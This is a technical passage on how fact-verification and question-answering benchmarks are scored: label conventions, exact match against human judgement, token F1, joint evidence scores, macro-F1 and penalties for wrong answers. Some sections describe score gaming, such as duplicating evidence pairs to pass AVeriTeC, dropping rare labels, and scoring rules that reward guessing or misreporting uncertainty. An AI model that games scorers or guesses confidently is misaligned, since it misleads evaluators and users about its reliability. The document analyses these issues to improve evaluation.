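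REFUTES doesn't mean the same thing in every benchmark. Thorne and colleagues preferred NEI for "Shakira is Canadian" when the evidence only calls her a Colombian singer. Aly, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *FEVEROUS*, found that verdict forced and unnatural, and told annotators to label a claim refuted if it would mislead them, given the evidence they had found. Under that rule, the claim about Shakira is refuted. A model could therefore give the same correctly spelled label for the same claim and evidence on both benchmarks and be right on only one.

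Aly and colleagues concede that their rule may be more ambiguous, because the verdict depends partly on what an annotator expects a Wikipedia article to mention. The FEVER rule is easier to apply consistently, but its verdicts can seem pedantic to ordinary readers. Exact match can work with either rule, as long as the prompt states which one applies.

### "Not supported", and evidence that is silent

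When a dataset has three labels, a verdict of "not supported" is too broad to match either REFUTES or NOT ENOUGH INFO (NEI), because it covers both. It is a complete answer if those two labels are merged. *TRUE* (2022), a study of methods for checking whether a text is consistent with its source, merges them in FEVER, counting supported claims as consistent and both refuted and NEI claims as inconsistent.

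Suppose a model perfectly sorts FEVER's development set, which has 3,333 claims for each label, into "supported" and "not supported". It scores 100% if those are the only two labels. Under FEVER's three labels, it scores 66.7% if "not supported" is counted as either REFUTES or NOT ENOUGH INFO, but 33.3% if "not supported" is counted as invalid, which is no better than giving every claim the same label. The model should lose points for failing to separate refuted claims from undecided ones, but the lowest score hides its ability to separate supported claims from the rest.

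Merging "refuted" and "insufficient" into one label can also mislead readers. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had language models write encyclopedia articles from memory and had another model, gpt-4.1-nano, check the claims. In a sample of gpt-5-mini's articles on subjects that Wikipedia covers, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted 1.2% and had too little information to settle 30.5%. Merging the last two groups would have put about 32% of the claims under "not supported", which readers could easily mistake for the share of errors.

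To keep the labels apart, the checking prompt has an explicit rule that a claim about something the evidence does not mention must be labeled "insufficient", never refuted. In the prompt's example, the claim is that a school was founded in 1920. Evidence that it was founded in 1850 refutes the claim. Evidence that the school is in Paris and offers art programs is insufficient, because it doesn't address the date.

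The rule did not fully solve the problem. As a further safeguard, a program changed "refuted" to "insufficient" whenever the judge's explanation contained a phrase such as "does not mention", which affected 2.3% of the refuted verdicts. This could also change a correct verdict, such as one explained by "The evidence does not mention 1920 and gives 1850 instead". A human annotator then reviewed 99 verdicts based on Wikipedia, 33 for each label. The annotator agreed with 93.9% of the "insufficient" verdicts but only 81.8% of the "refuted" ones, and would have labelled 24 of the 99 claims refuted. This is one person's reading of a small sample, but it suggests that the judge still found contradictions where there were none.

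### Converting one label set into another

Researchers often convert verdicts from one label set to another so that they can combine datasets or simplify scoring. A conversion is safe if every case under the old label also falls under the new one. For example, it is safe to convert REFUTES to "not supported", but not the reverse.

Journalists' verdicts are especially hard to convert, because many are free text. Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues (2023), in *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models*, collected 20,871 claims that professional fact-checkers had reviewed, and sorted the verdicts into true, false or other by the words they contained. They labeled a claim false if its verdict contained "false" or "scam", and true if "correct" remained after they had filtered out "not correct". This gave 1,710 true claims, 12,515 false ones and 6,646 others.

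Such rules rely on fact-checkers choosing their words carefully, which they usually do. Taken literally, though, the rule for "false" would also match "partly false". The third category includes verdicts that are neither "true" nor quite "false". For example, fact-checkers called the claim that 19.2 million people in the UK declined their first Covid-19 vaccine an overestimate, because it included many children who had never been offered the vaccine. Bashlovkina and colleagues left this category out of their main score, which therefore covers only the 68% of claims with a clear-cut verdict.

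Other researchers have instead converted awkward verdicts to NEI. In one dataset, according to Guo and colleagues, these were "mixture", "unproven" and "undetermined". "Unproven" fits well enough, but "mixture" is much like "conflicting evidence", since there may be plenty of evidence, some for the claim and some against it. After the conversion, a claim with strong evidence on both sides has the same label as a claim with no evidence. If a model answers "conflicting evidence", exact match gives it 0 unless the reply is also converted to NEI.

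Guo and colleagues also describe a politician who claims that both unemployment and productivity have improved, when only one has. A fact-checker might call this "half true". Under the conversion just described, a "mixture" verdict on it would become NEI. In FEVEROUS it would be refuted, because refuting one part of a claim is enough. The evidence is the same each time, so a model has no basis for choosing a label unless the prompt explains the scheme. Guo and colleagues suggest splitting such claims into their parts when building a dataset, which would avoid this problem.

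### How often a mismatched answer is right

Open answers have no official list of meanings, so researchers have to ask people whether two answers are equivalent. Bulian and colleagues collected SQuAD answers that had failed to match a reference answer and had raters compare each with the reference. The raters judged 55% of these pairs equivalent. Where several raters saw the same pair, they all agreed in over 88% of cases, so equivalence is not purely subjective.

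The effect on scores was large even for systems that copy their answers from the passage. XLNet scored 88.6% under exact match and 96.7% under human judgement, while Luke, the leading system at the time, scored 89.8% and 96.8%. Luke's lead was therefore 1.2 points under exact match but only 0.1 under human judgement.

Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2021), in *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition*, did a similar check on eight systems that answered questions without being given a passage. Each question had up to five reference answers. Three annotators rated every answer "definitely correct", "possibly correct" or "definitely incorrect". Counting only the definitely correct answers, accuracy was 18% to 32% higher in relative terms than under exact match. Two pairs of neighbouring systems swapped ranks. In one pair, Microsoft's UnitedQA scored 54.0% and Facebook's Hybrid system 53.9% under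 exact match, but under human judgement UnitedQA scored 65.8% and Hybrid 67.4%.

Min and colleagues then examined 50 questions on which annotators had judged an answer definitely correct although it did not match the reference answer. In 60% of them, an answer meant the same as the reference, as with "about 930 BCE" and "around 930 BCE". In 20%, the question was ambiguous about whom or what it referred to, and in 14%, the answer was more or less specific than the reference.

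Some of the ambiguous questions had no settled answer, so human-judged accuracy on them depends on who the annotators are. "Who has the most Superbowl rings" could be about a player, a team or anyone, including coaches. Two of three annotators called Tom Brady definitely correct, although two coaches have more rings. All three gave different judgments on the Pittsburgh Steelers, the right answer if the question is about teams.

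### What happened when chat-style models arrived

*Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known study of this problem. It compared twelve systems on 301 questions drawn at random from NQ-OPEN, a benchmark of factual questions that systems must answer without being given a passage. Ten systems searched Wikipedia for their answers. The other two were OpenAI's InstructGPT prompted with only the question (zero-shot) and the same model prompted with 64 example questions and answers as well (few-shot).

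The twelve systems produced 1,490 distinct question-answer pairs. Two of the researchers judged each pair, using a search engine where necessary. They did not know which system had written an answer or whether it was a reference answer. A third person settled the 202 pairs (13.6%) on which they disagreed. The team then added the accepted answers to the references and recomputed each system's accuracy.

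They also tried three automatic judges. BEM is a small language model that Bulian and colleagues had trained on their raters' decisions. The other two were InstructGPT and GPT-4, which judged whether an answer was correct given the question and a reference answer. The table shows accuracy in percent for five of the twelve systems.

| System | Exact match | Humans | BEM | InstructGPT as judge | GPT-4 as judge |
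|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, zero-shot | 12.6 | 71.4 | 63.5 | 77.1 | 68.8 |
| InstructGPT, few-shot | 33.9 | 75.8 | 59.5 | 67.8 | 68.8 |
| DPR | 45.9 | 58.8 | 52.5 | 55.1 | 56.5 |
| FiD-KD | 50.8 | 73.1 | 65.8 | 70.4 | 69.4 |
| EMDR² | 53.2 | 73.1 | 64.5 | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Rank correlation with humans, all twelve | 0.23 | | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Zero-shot InstructGPT scored 12.6% under exact match but 71.4% under human judgment, and few-shot InstructGPT moved from second-last to first in the ranking. The 64 examples in the few-shot prompt raised the model's exact-match score by 21.3 points but its human-judged accuracy by only 4.4. Most of the apparent gain evidently came from learning to phrase answers the way the benchmark does.

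The rank correlation here is Kendall's tau, which is the number of system pairs that the two scorers put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Twelve systems make 66 pairs. By the published accuracies, exact match and the humans put 39 pairs in the same order and 24 in opposite orders, and the other three are ties, so tau is 15/66, or 0.23.

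Of the 24 reversed pairs, 17 involve InstructGPT. Without its two entries, tau would be about 0.64. Exact match therefore ranked systems tolerably well when all of them had learned to give short answers, but poorly when a model with a different style was included. Across all twelve systems, token F1 did only slightly better than exact match, with a tau of 0.37.

### Why exact match rejected 493 correct answers

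Kamalloo and colleagues sorted the 493 answers that people accepted and exact match rejected. These were the three largest groups.

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning, different words | 50.3% | "B. R. Ambedkar" and "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" |
| Question with many right answers | 20.6% | "The United States Postal Service" as an example of a US government monopoly, missing from the references |
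| More or less specific than the reference | 15.0% | "1960" and "July 4, 1960" for when the flag gained its 50th star |

Most of the rest came from ambiguous questions and wrong references. The answers that meant the same as the reference include whole sentences that contain it, such as "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" for "1995". These made up 10.1% of all 493 cases. Another 11.4% differed from the reference only by a few added or missing words, such as "citizens" and "ordinary citizens".

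Only the first group contains answers equivalent to a reference. The Postal Service is another correct answer, but it does not mean the same as any other monopoly on the list. Likewise, "Jicheng" and "Peking" are different former names of Beijing, and either one answers a question about what the city used to be called. If the only reference were "Peking", a program that compares meanings perfectly would still reject "Jicheng" unless it also knew that both are former names of the city.

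How judges rate the third group depends on which standard they apply. If the reference is "1960", then "July 4, 1960" adds relevant detail and passes Bulian and colleagues' test. If the reference is the full date, "1960" arguably fails because it drops information. Kamalloo and colleagues accepted answers at either level of detail because they asked whether an answer was correct, not whether it could replace the reference. This more generous standard accounts for some of the difference between exact match and human judgement.

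### Patterns instead of fixed strings

Since many of the mismatches were superficial, Kamalloo and colleagues also tested references written as regular expressions, which are search patterns that can make part of an answer optional. Such a pattern can accept a year with or without the day and month. The team used CuratedTREC 2002, a set of 444 questions whose references are regular expressions, and judged 1,872 answers from seven of the twelve systems by hand.

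Pattern matching on CuratedTREC underestimated accuracy by 9.9 points on average, compared with 24 points for exact match on NQ-OPEN. It also ranked the systems as people did, except for the two versions of InstructGPT. The patterns only partly explain these results, because the makers of CuratedTREC had already removed ambiguous and outdated questions. Pattern matching also requires someone to write a pattern for every question and anticipate how a correct answer might vary.

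The remaining errors were large enough to change a conclusion about twenty years of progress. LCCmain2002, a hand-engineered system from 2002, beat every modern system in the test under pattern matching. BEM and both language-model judges also ranked it above the two versions of InstructGPT. Only the human judges put both versions ahead of it, by 1.9 and 2.9 points.

### Errors of the automatic judges

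On NQ-OPEN, the automatic judges accepted most of the correct answers that exact match had rejected. Of 493 such answers, BEM still rejected 217, InstructGPT 149 and GPT-4 137. The judges did well on rewordings and differences in detail but less well on questions with many right answers. They hardly helped when the question was ambiguous or the reference was wrong, as expected, since they rely on the reference.

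The model judges also accepted some wrong answers, which exact match rarely does. People rejected 86 of zero-shot InstructGPT's answers, and 47 of these contained details that the researchers could not trace to any source. InstructGPT as a judge accepted 30 of the 47, BEM accepted 18 and GPT-4 accepted 9. InstructGPT's longer answers had more room for made-up details, which the judges often missed. This helps explain why BEM and InstructGPT both ranked the zero-shot version above the few-shot one, although people preferred the few-shot version.

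GPT-4 also wrongly rejected "Jermaine Jackson" as the singer of a duet with Michael Jackson, apparently because it relied on memorized information instead of the reference answers, which included his name. Twice it replied "No, the candidate is correct", which gives a parser the kind of contradictory verdict discussed in the previous section.

### What newer models change

These figures are dated, since InstructGPT is from 2022. A current model is unlikely to lose 59 points to exact match if the prompt asks for a short answer, because such a prompt now removes most of the whole-sentence answers and many of the superfluous words. Without that instruction, a model will still tend to answer in sentences, which fail exact match.

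Better models don't solve problems that come from the questions and references. A model that answers "the Postal Service" will still be marked wrong, because that answer is missing from the list. Scoring may even get worse on questions that depend on the date, such as one about the latest series of *Keeping Up with the Kardashians*, on which the annotators disagreed. A more up-to-date model is less likely to give the answer that was current when someone wrote the reference.

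As with failed extractions, a larger share of the zeros are false rejections when the model is better. By the figures above, about 43% of EMDR²'s zeros were false rejections. If a model were right 95% of the time and its correct answers matched a reference as often as EMDR²'s did, the share would be roughly five in six.

### Which of these problems affect a fixed set of labels

Different wording for the same meaning, the largest cause of exact-match failures in the study by Kamalloo and colleagues, also affects fact verification. A model can write "contradicted by the evidence" instead of REFUTES, or put the correct label inside a sentence, just as it can answer a question with "B. R. Ambedkar" instead of the full name. But fact verification uses few enough labels that a prompt can define each one and a researcher can list the acceptable paraphrases before seeing any replies.

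Some questions have many right answers, but each claim in FEVER has only one right label. Exact match also can't reject a correct FEVER verdict for being more or less detailed than the reference, as long as the model uses the benchmark's own labels, because none of them is a broader version of another. "Not supported" is broader, since it covers both REFUTES and NEI, but it isn't a correct answer because the task asks the model to choose between those two. This differs from answering "1960" when asked when something happened, which is correct even if the reference gives the day.

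Wrong references and ambiguity can affect any benchmark, but in fact verification the ambiguity lies in the claim instead of the question. Thorne and colleagues excluded 6.63% of their claims as too vague or ambiguous, but some ambiguous claims are hard to spot. In their example, "David Beckham was with United", annotators could easily take a sentence about Manchester United as support because they knew which Wikipedia page the claim was about. A model that sees only the claim has to guess which United it refers to, and there are many, including United Airlines. NEI would be a reasonable reply, but it wouldn't match the reference SUPPORTS even if the scorer accepted paraphrases.

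## Partial credit for near misses, evidence and abstention

Exact match gives 0 to a date one year out, to a verdict of "not enough information" on a refuted claim, and to the reply "I don't know". It gives 1 to a correct verdict based on irrelevant evidence. Many researchers would score some of these outputs differently, but "partial credit" can mean several things. A scorer can count the words an output shares with the reference, weigh how serious a wrong verdict is, or check which parts of the task the system completed. A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

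### Counting shared words

Question-answering papers often report token F1 next to exact match. The scorer normalises the output and the reference, splits both into words and counts the words they share, ignoring order. If the output has m words, the reference has n and they share s, then

token F1 = 2s / (m + n).

This is the harmonic mean of precision (s/m, the share of the output's words that are in the reference) and recall (s/n, the share of the reference's words that are in the output). If a question has several references, the scorer keeps the highest result.

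On one SQuAD question, the model's output was "monsoon trough" and the reference was "movement of the monsoon trough". Normalisation removes "the", leaving two words in the output and four in the reference. Two words are shared, so token F1 is 4/6, or 0.67. That seems fair for an answer that only lacks some inessential words, but token F1 scores other answers less sensibly.

| Output | Reference | Token F1 | Correct? |
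|---|---|---|---|
| monsoon trough | movement of the monsoon trough | 0.67 | Yes |
| 1960 | July 4, 1960 | 0.50 | Yes, if the year is enough |
| Queen Bees | women | 0 | Yes, in that passage |
| July 4, 1961 | July 4, 1960 | 0.67 | No |
| P is not equal to NP | NP is not equal to co-NP | 0.83 | No |
| not approved by the Senate | approved by the Senate | 0.86 | No |

The three wrong answers all score at least as high as the three right ones. Adding "not" reverses the meaning of the last answer but lowers its score by only 0.14, because token F1 gives every word equal weight. Token F1 works best for systems that copy their answers from a passage, since their near misses mostly come from starting or stopping the copy in the wrong place. It is much less reliable for models that write their own sentences.

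Token F1 is meaningless for verdict labels because it depends on how the labels are worded. SUPPORTS and REFUTES have no words in common, so token F1 gives the same score as exact match. If the labels are SUPPORTED and NOT SUPPORTED, a system that picks the wrong one can still score 0.67 because the labels share a word. Renaming them A and B would reduce that score to 0, even though the verdicts would be the same.

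### Giving credit for a close verdict

Suppose two systems judge the same ten claims, all of which are either supported or refuted, and each gets seven right. On the other three, System A answers "not enough information" (NEI) and System B gives the opposite of the right verdict. Both get an exact-match score of 7 out of 10, but B is worse for a website that hides refuted posts. Each of B's errors either hides a true post or marks a false one as supported, while A leaves the three posts for a person to check.

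A scoring table can distinguish the two systems. It sets how much credit each output earns against each reference label, so some kinds of mistakes can lose more credit than others.

| Output | Reference SUPPORTS | Reference REFUTES | Reference NEI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUPPORTS | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| REFUTES | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| NEI | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

With this table, A scores 8.5 and B still scores 7. Exact match is the special case in which every off-diagonal entry is 0.

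Someone has to choose the credit of 0.5, and that choice can change which system ranks higher. Suppose System C gets eight claims right and reverses the other two, so it scores 8 whatever NEI is worth. If NEI earns a credit of w on a supported or refuted claim, A scores 7 + 3w and beats C whenever w is more than a third. A would lose at 0.3 and win at 0.5, and the data provide no basis for choosing between those values. Half credit is also generous to a system that answers NEI to every claim without doing any work, which would score 66.7% on FEVER's balanced test set, up from 33.3% under exact match.

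A deeper objection is that NEI isn't halfway between true and false. *LOREN* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that checks a claim phrase by phrase and derives the label from the results. A claim is supported if the evidence supports every phrase, refuted if the evidence contradicts at least one, and NEI if the evidence contradicts none but leaves at least one open. A claim with nine confirmed phrases and one open phrase is therefore NEI, and so is a claim that the evidence doesn't address at all.

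Giving half credit for NEI when the correct label is SUPPORTS or REFUTES can even reward a system for misreporting the evidence. Suppose the system assigns a probability of 50% to SUPPORTS, 40% to REFUTES and 10% to NEI. Answering SUPPORTS earns 0.5 on average, while answering NEI earns 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55, so the label with the lowest probability has the highest expected score. The system should report uncertainty about which way the evidence points, but FEVER has no label for that.

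Closeness makes more sense for labels that form a scale. LIAR, a dataset of 12,836 statements rated by professional fact-checkers, has six: pants on fire, false, barely true, half true, mostly true and true. If k is a label's position from 1 to 6, the mean absolute error is

MAE = (1/N) · Σᵢ |k(yᵢ) − k(rᵢ)|,

where yᵢ is the system's label and rᵢ the reference label for statement i. Lower is better. Calling a true statement "mostly true" is an error of 1, and calling it "pants on fire" is an error of 5. Exact match gives 0 for both.

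The two measures can rank systems differently. A system that is always one step off has an exact-match score of 0% and an MAE of 1. A system that is right half the time and three steps off otherwise scores 50% but has a worse MAE, 1.5. MAE can also reward a system for choosing a middle label. If all six labels are equally common, answering "half true" every time also gives an MAE of 1.5.

MAE also treats the steps as equally large, which is doubtful when "half true" can describe a mixture of true and false claims rather than a degree of truth. Some statements have no natural place on the scale. Guo and colleagues give the example "I have never lost a game of chess", which is true but misleading if the speaker has never played. Errors also can't be compared across datasets with different scales. In one collection drawn from many fact-checking websites, the websites' labels were not put on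 a common scale because this was too difficult.

### Right verdict, wrong evidence

FEVER requires systems to submit evidence as well as a label, and its official ranking uses the FEVER score, which combines the two. A system scores 1 on a claim if its label is right and its submitted sentences include at least one complete set of evidence that annotators recorded, and 0 otherwise. The exception is a claim correctly labelled "not enough info" (NEI), which scores 1 without evidence.

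One claim in the dataset is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. One sentence places the riots in Los Angeles County, and another, on a different page, says that this county is the most populous. A system that answers SUPPORTS but submits only the first sentence gets 0. About 17% of claims need more than one sentence as evidence.

The joint score is stricter than exact match because it adds a condition, so it can never exceed label accuracy. Publishing both figures provides the partial credit, since readers can see which part of the task a system can do. Thorne and colleagues report that one system in the 2018 competition had the seventh-best label accuracy, 57.32%, but a FEVER score of only 22.89%, ranking 22nd of 24. Nine of the 24 entries scored below the 33.33% that a system could have achieved by answering NEI to everything.

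There are good reasons to give less credit for a right label without the right evidence. With only three labels, a system can be right by luck, and it can also be right for a bad reason. According to Guo and colleagues, researchers found that models trained on FEVER relied largely on telltale words in the claims, which let them predict a label without weighing any evidence. A label without evidence is also of little use to readers, who can't check it and may not be persuaded by it.

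The argument against requiring systems to match the annotated evidence is that annotators missed some of it, so a system can lose its point for finding a valid sentence they overlooked. Volunteers who checked 618 claims after the competition found 308 valid sets of evidence that were missing from the dataset. At least one system had failed on each of the claims they checked, so the rate of missing evidence is probably lower in the whole dataset.

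The FEVER score doesn't penalise irrelevant evidence, so it favours systems that submit many sentences. The third-placed team found complete evidence for 85% of the claims that needed it, though only 24% of its sentences were relevant. Papelo finished fourth because it found complete evidence for only 50% of those claims, even though 92% of its sentences were relevant.

Exempting NEI from the evidence requirement creates another distortion, because a system can score higher on average by choosing the label it thinks is less likely. Suppose a system thinks SUPPORTS is 60% likely and NEI 40%, and that if SUPPORTS is right, the system's evidence has a 60% chance of being complete. SUPPORTS then earns 0.36 on average and NEI earns 0.40. FEVEROUS requires evidence for NEI too.

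### How much of a gain comes from better evidence

A rise in a joint score could come from better verdicts, better evidence or both. To separate these effects on 7,890 FEVEROUS claims, Chen and Li kept four trained classifiers fixed and replaced the evidence from one retrieval system, DCUF, with evidence from a newer one, UnifEE. The average joint score rose by 9.61 percentage points, while label accuracy rose by only 1.96.

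They then scored every combination of verdicts and evidence, including those in which a classifier had reached its verdicts from the other system's evidence. The table shows the joint scores.

| Verdicts based on | Submitted with DCUF evidence | Submitted with UnifEE evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DCUF evidence | 32.41 | 40.33 |
| UnifEE evidence | 32.94 | 42.02 |

Replacing only the submitted evidence raises the score from 32.41 to 40.33, a gain of 7.92 points. Updating the verdicts then adds 1.69. If the verdicts are updated first, they add 0.53 and the new evidence adds 9.08. In both orders, most of the gain comes from better evidence. The total gain of 9.61 points is therefore a poor measure of improved judgment, though it is a real improvement if the aim is to give readers evidence they can check.

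A separate test with Qwen shows how this happens on a claim about an album by the band Mizmaar. The annotated evidence consists of four sentences. Qwen correctly answered SUPPORTS with the evidence from each of two search methods, but the answer scored 1 with the method that had found all four sentences and 0 with the method that had missed one.

The result is limited because the classifiers were trained on DCUF evidence, which may have made their verdicts on UnifEE's evidence less accurate. They also never predicted NEI, so all 501 NEI claims scored 0 throughout.

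Readers can't work out a joint score from separate averages. If a system has the right label on 60% of claims and complete evidence on 60%, its joint score could be anything from 20% to 60%, depending on how many claims are in both groups. Chen and Li therefore recommend saving the verdict and evidence for each claim and publishing all four scores.

### When the evidence is free text

AVeriTeC uses real-world claims and has no fixed list of evidence sentences to match. A system submits up to ten question-answer pairs, and the scorer compares them with the annotators' pairs. It matches each annotator pair to a different submitted pair so that the total similarity is as high as possible, then divides that total by the number of annotator pairs. An annotator pair with no match counts as 0. The AVeriTeC score for a claim is 1 if the label is correct and this average reaches a threshold, here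 0.25, and 0 otherwise.

The similarity measure, METEOR, is similar to token F1 but more flexible, so the score still depends on counting shared words. A system can also raise its score by padding its submission. Suppose the reference has four items and a system submits two, each with a similarity of 0.4 to the reference item it is matched with. The average is 0.8/4 = 0.2, which fails. If the system submits both items twice, and each copy has a similarity of 0.15 to one of the remaining reference items, the average rises to 0.275 and the claim passes.

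*Multi-hop Evidence Pursuit Meets the Web* (Malon, 2024) describes the system built on GPT-4o that Papelo entered in the 2024 competition. Submitting each of the system's five question-and-answer pairs twice raised its AVeriTeC score on the development set from 48.6% to 51.0%, even though the verdicts and the information in the evidence stayed the same.

### Leaving out the rare labels

Papelo's system also shows that a single accuracy figure can hide the fact that a system never predicts some labels. AVeriTeC has four labels, but 85% of its development claims are supported or refuted. The other two labels, for insufficient and for conflicting evidence, cover about 7% each. When GPT-4o could choose any of the four, it picked insufficient evidence too often, and its accuracy on the first 200 claims was 41.5%. When the prompt offered only supported and refuted, accuracy rose to 75.0%. Malon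 concluded that it was always best to guess one of the common labels.

Macro-F1 is a common safeguard against this. For each label, the scorer computes

F1 = 2 × (correct uses of the label) / (outputs with the label + references with the label),

and then takes the plain average over all the labels. A rare label counts as much as a common one, and a label that the system never uses contributes 0.

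Here, though, dropping the two rare labels also raises macro-F1, from about 0.32 with four labels to 0.39 with two, based on Malon's figures for each label. GPT-4o had identified the rare labels so poorly (F1 of 0.15 and 0.07) that dropping them sacrificed little. The increase is much smaller than the near doubling of accuracy. Dropping the labels was a sensible way to raise the score, but the resulting fact-checker could never report that the evidence was thin or contradictory.

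Chen and Li describe a case in which the two measures moved in opposite directions. A FEVEROUS system almost never answered NEI, so a rule changed its verdict to NEI whenever other models gave that label a probability of at least 23%. Macro-F1 rose from 49.34% to 54.16%, but accuracy fell from 72.05% to 69.01%. Judging from the published figures, the rule gained about 97 correct NEI verdicts and lost about 337 correct verdicts of other kinds. Macro-F1 still rose because NEI makes up 6% of the claims but its F1 score counts for a third of the average. The trade would be reasonable only if catching unsupported claims mattered a great deal.

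### Why all-or-nothing scoring favours guessing

Sometimes a model should give no answer. If its best answer has probability p of being right, giving that answer scores p on average under exact match, while "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing therefore raises the expected score whenever p is above zero, even for a stranger's birthday, where a random date has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. With three verdicts to choose from, the most likely one always has at least a 1-in-3 chance.

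Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that this holds for any scoring rule that gives 1 to right answers and 0 to everything else. They argue that such scoring helps explain why models still state falsehoods confidently, since developers tune models to do well on tests that use it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) found that four more gave none either, including MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

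*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. A language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the question is which Dutch player scored and the reference answer is Wout Weghorst, "I don't know" counts as not attempted. A response that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too is incorrect, because the addition contradicts the reference even though it is hedged.

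OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a shorter article on the work by Kalai and colleagues, gives SimpleQA results for two models. One answered 22% of questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. The other answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The table shows their scores under four rules, with penalties in points per wrong answer.

| Scoring rule | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
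|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 22 | 24 |
| SimpleQA's F-score | 29.7 | 24.1 |
| Penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Penalty of 9 | −212 | −651 |

Accuracy puts o4-mini ahead, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Any penalty above about 0.04 reverses the order.

The F-score in the table is the harmonic mean of accuracy over all questions and accuracy over attempted questions, which is different from token F1. With C correct answers, A attempts and N questions, it equals 2C/(N + A). *Thomson* (2026) still reports it for a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA. The F-score discourages wild guesses but not all guesses. One more attempt with probability p of being correct adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises the expected score whenever p is more than half the current score. A model with an F-score of 40% can therefore expect to gain by answering any question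 it has more than a 20% chance of getting right.

### Penalties for wrong answers

Wei and colleagues suggest closing this loophole by giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for no answer and a fixed penalty for a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues link the penalty to a confidence threshold t. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t), then answering earns

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

on average, which is positive only if p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. A threshold of 0 gives exact match.

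They want the prompt to state the threshold, and they want existing benchmarks to do this, because a few new tests would have little influence while many old ones still reward guessing. If the threshold is hidden, whether a cautious model or a bold one scores higher depends on the penalty, and neither behavior is wrong. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) deducts 4 points for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 80%, but doesn't tell the systems this. It aims to measure how products behave as sold, and customers rarely state a threshold either. Both choices are defensible. Stating the threshold tests whether a model can adjust its caution when told to, while hiding it tests how cautious the model is by default.

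*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) already uses a similar approach. It gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one over 6,000 questions, and tells models to answer only if they are confident. In the first results, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%. Claude 4.1 Opus had an accuracy of 36% but came first overall, with a score of 4.8, because it made fewer mistakes. A near miss earns 0, the same as no answer. For example, "25" is a near miss if the question asks for one decimal place and the answer is 24.8. A model that declined every question would also have scored 0 and ranked fourth of 36 models. Jackson and colleagues point out that no real model came close to doing this, as even the one that answered least often attempted 42% of the questions.

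Whether new scoring rules would make models more honest depends on how developers respond. The evidence from training is encouraging. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* notes that some benchmarks are also used as training material, so their scoring rules shape the model directly. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) rewarded Qwen3-8B equally for a correct answer and for admitting uncertainty. The model then declined 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Because it answered fewer questions, its accuracy over all of them fell slightly, so exact match would rate the trained model as worse. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" cut wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially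 in larger models.

Penalties make the scorer's mistakes more harmful. Under exact match, a model loses 1 point when a correct answer is rejected. With a penalty of 4, it loses 5, the point it earned plus the penalty. If the scorer falsely rejects 5% of a model's outputs, the score drops by 25 points per 100 questions. A benchmark with penalties therefore needs a better test of correctness than string equality. It also needs a reliable way to tell abstentions from invalid outputs, or it would have the same loophole as SciFact's F1.

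In fact verification, the simplest approach is to add "unsure" as a separate reply and keep NEI for statements about the evidence. The size of the penalty for wrong verdicts can then determine which model scores higher. In the study by Saju and colleagues, GPT-3.5 gave more right verdicts than GPT-4o (58% of all claims against 42%) but also more wrong ones (25% against 15%). GPT-3.5 scores higher if wrong verdicts carry no penalty, but GPT-4o overtakes it once the penalty exceeds about 1.6 times the credit for a right verdict. That penalty corresponds to wanting a verdict only when it is at least 61% likely to be right.

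## When the reference label is wrong or disputed

Even a scorer that parses every reply correctly will misjudge some if the reference labels are wrong. Suppose an annotator clicks SUPPORTS by mistake for "Fiji's largest island is Kauai". A model that answers REFUTES then gets 0, a false rejection, and a model that answers SUPPORTS gets 1, a false acceptance.

FEVER and FEVEROUS would label "Shakira is Canadian" differently on the same evidence, though neither label would be a careless mistake. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes errors, where an annotator chose a label for an invalid reason such as misreading the evidence, from human label variation, where annotators have valid reasons for different labels. Benchmark makers can correct an error, but when a claim is disputed they have to drop it, pick a side or record the disagreement.

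Label errors scattered at random do limited damage. If there are two labels and a share e of the references is wrong, a model with true accuracy a scores

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

on average, because a wrong reference gives credit only to a wrong answer. With 6.7% of the labels wrong, models with true accuracies of 95% and 85% would score 89.0% and 80.3%. The gap shrinks but the order stays the same. Bad labels can reverse the order only if they hurt one model more than the other, for instance because the other tends to make the same mistakes as the annotators.

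### Searching fourteen benchmarks for bad labels

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, took 1,749 pairs of a document and a statement from 14 fact-verification benchmarks. They reduced the labels to two, "attributable" if the document supports the whole statement and "not attributable" otherwise. Checking a pair took about four minutes, so they used language models to choose which ones to read:

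1. Four models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) judged every pair and explained their verdicts. On 40% of the pairs, at least one model disagreed with the label.
2. GPT-4o-mini then checked the explanations for completeness, consistency with the verdict and sound inferences. Only 344 pairs passed all three checks.
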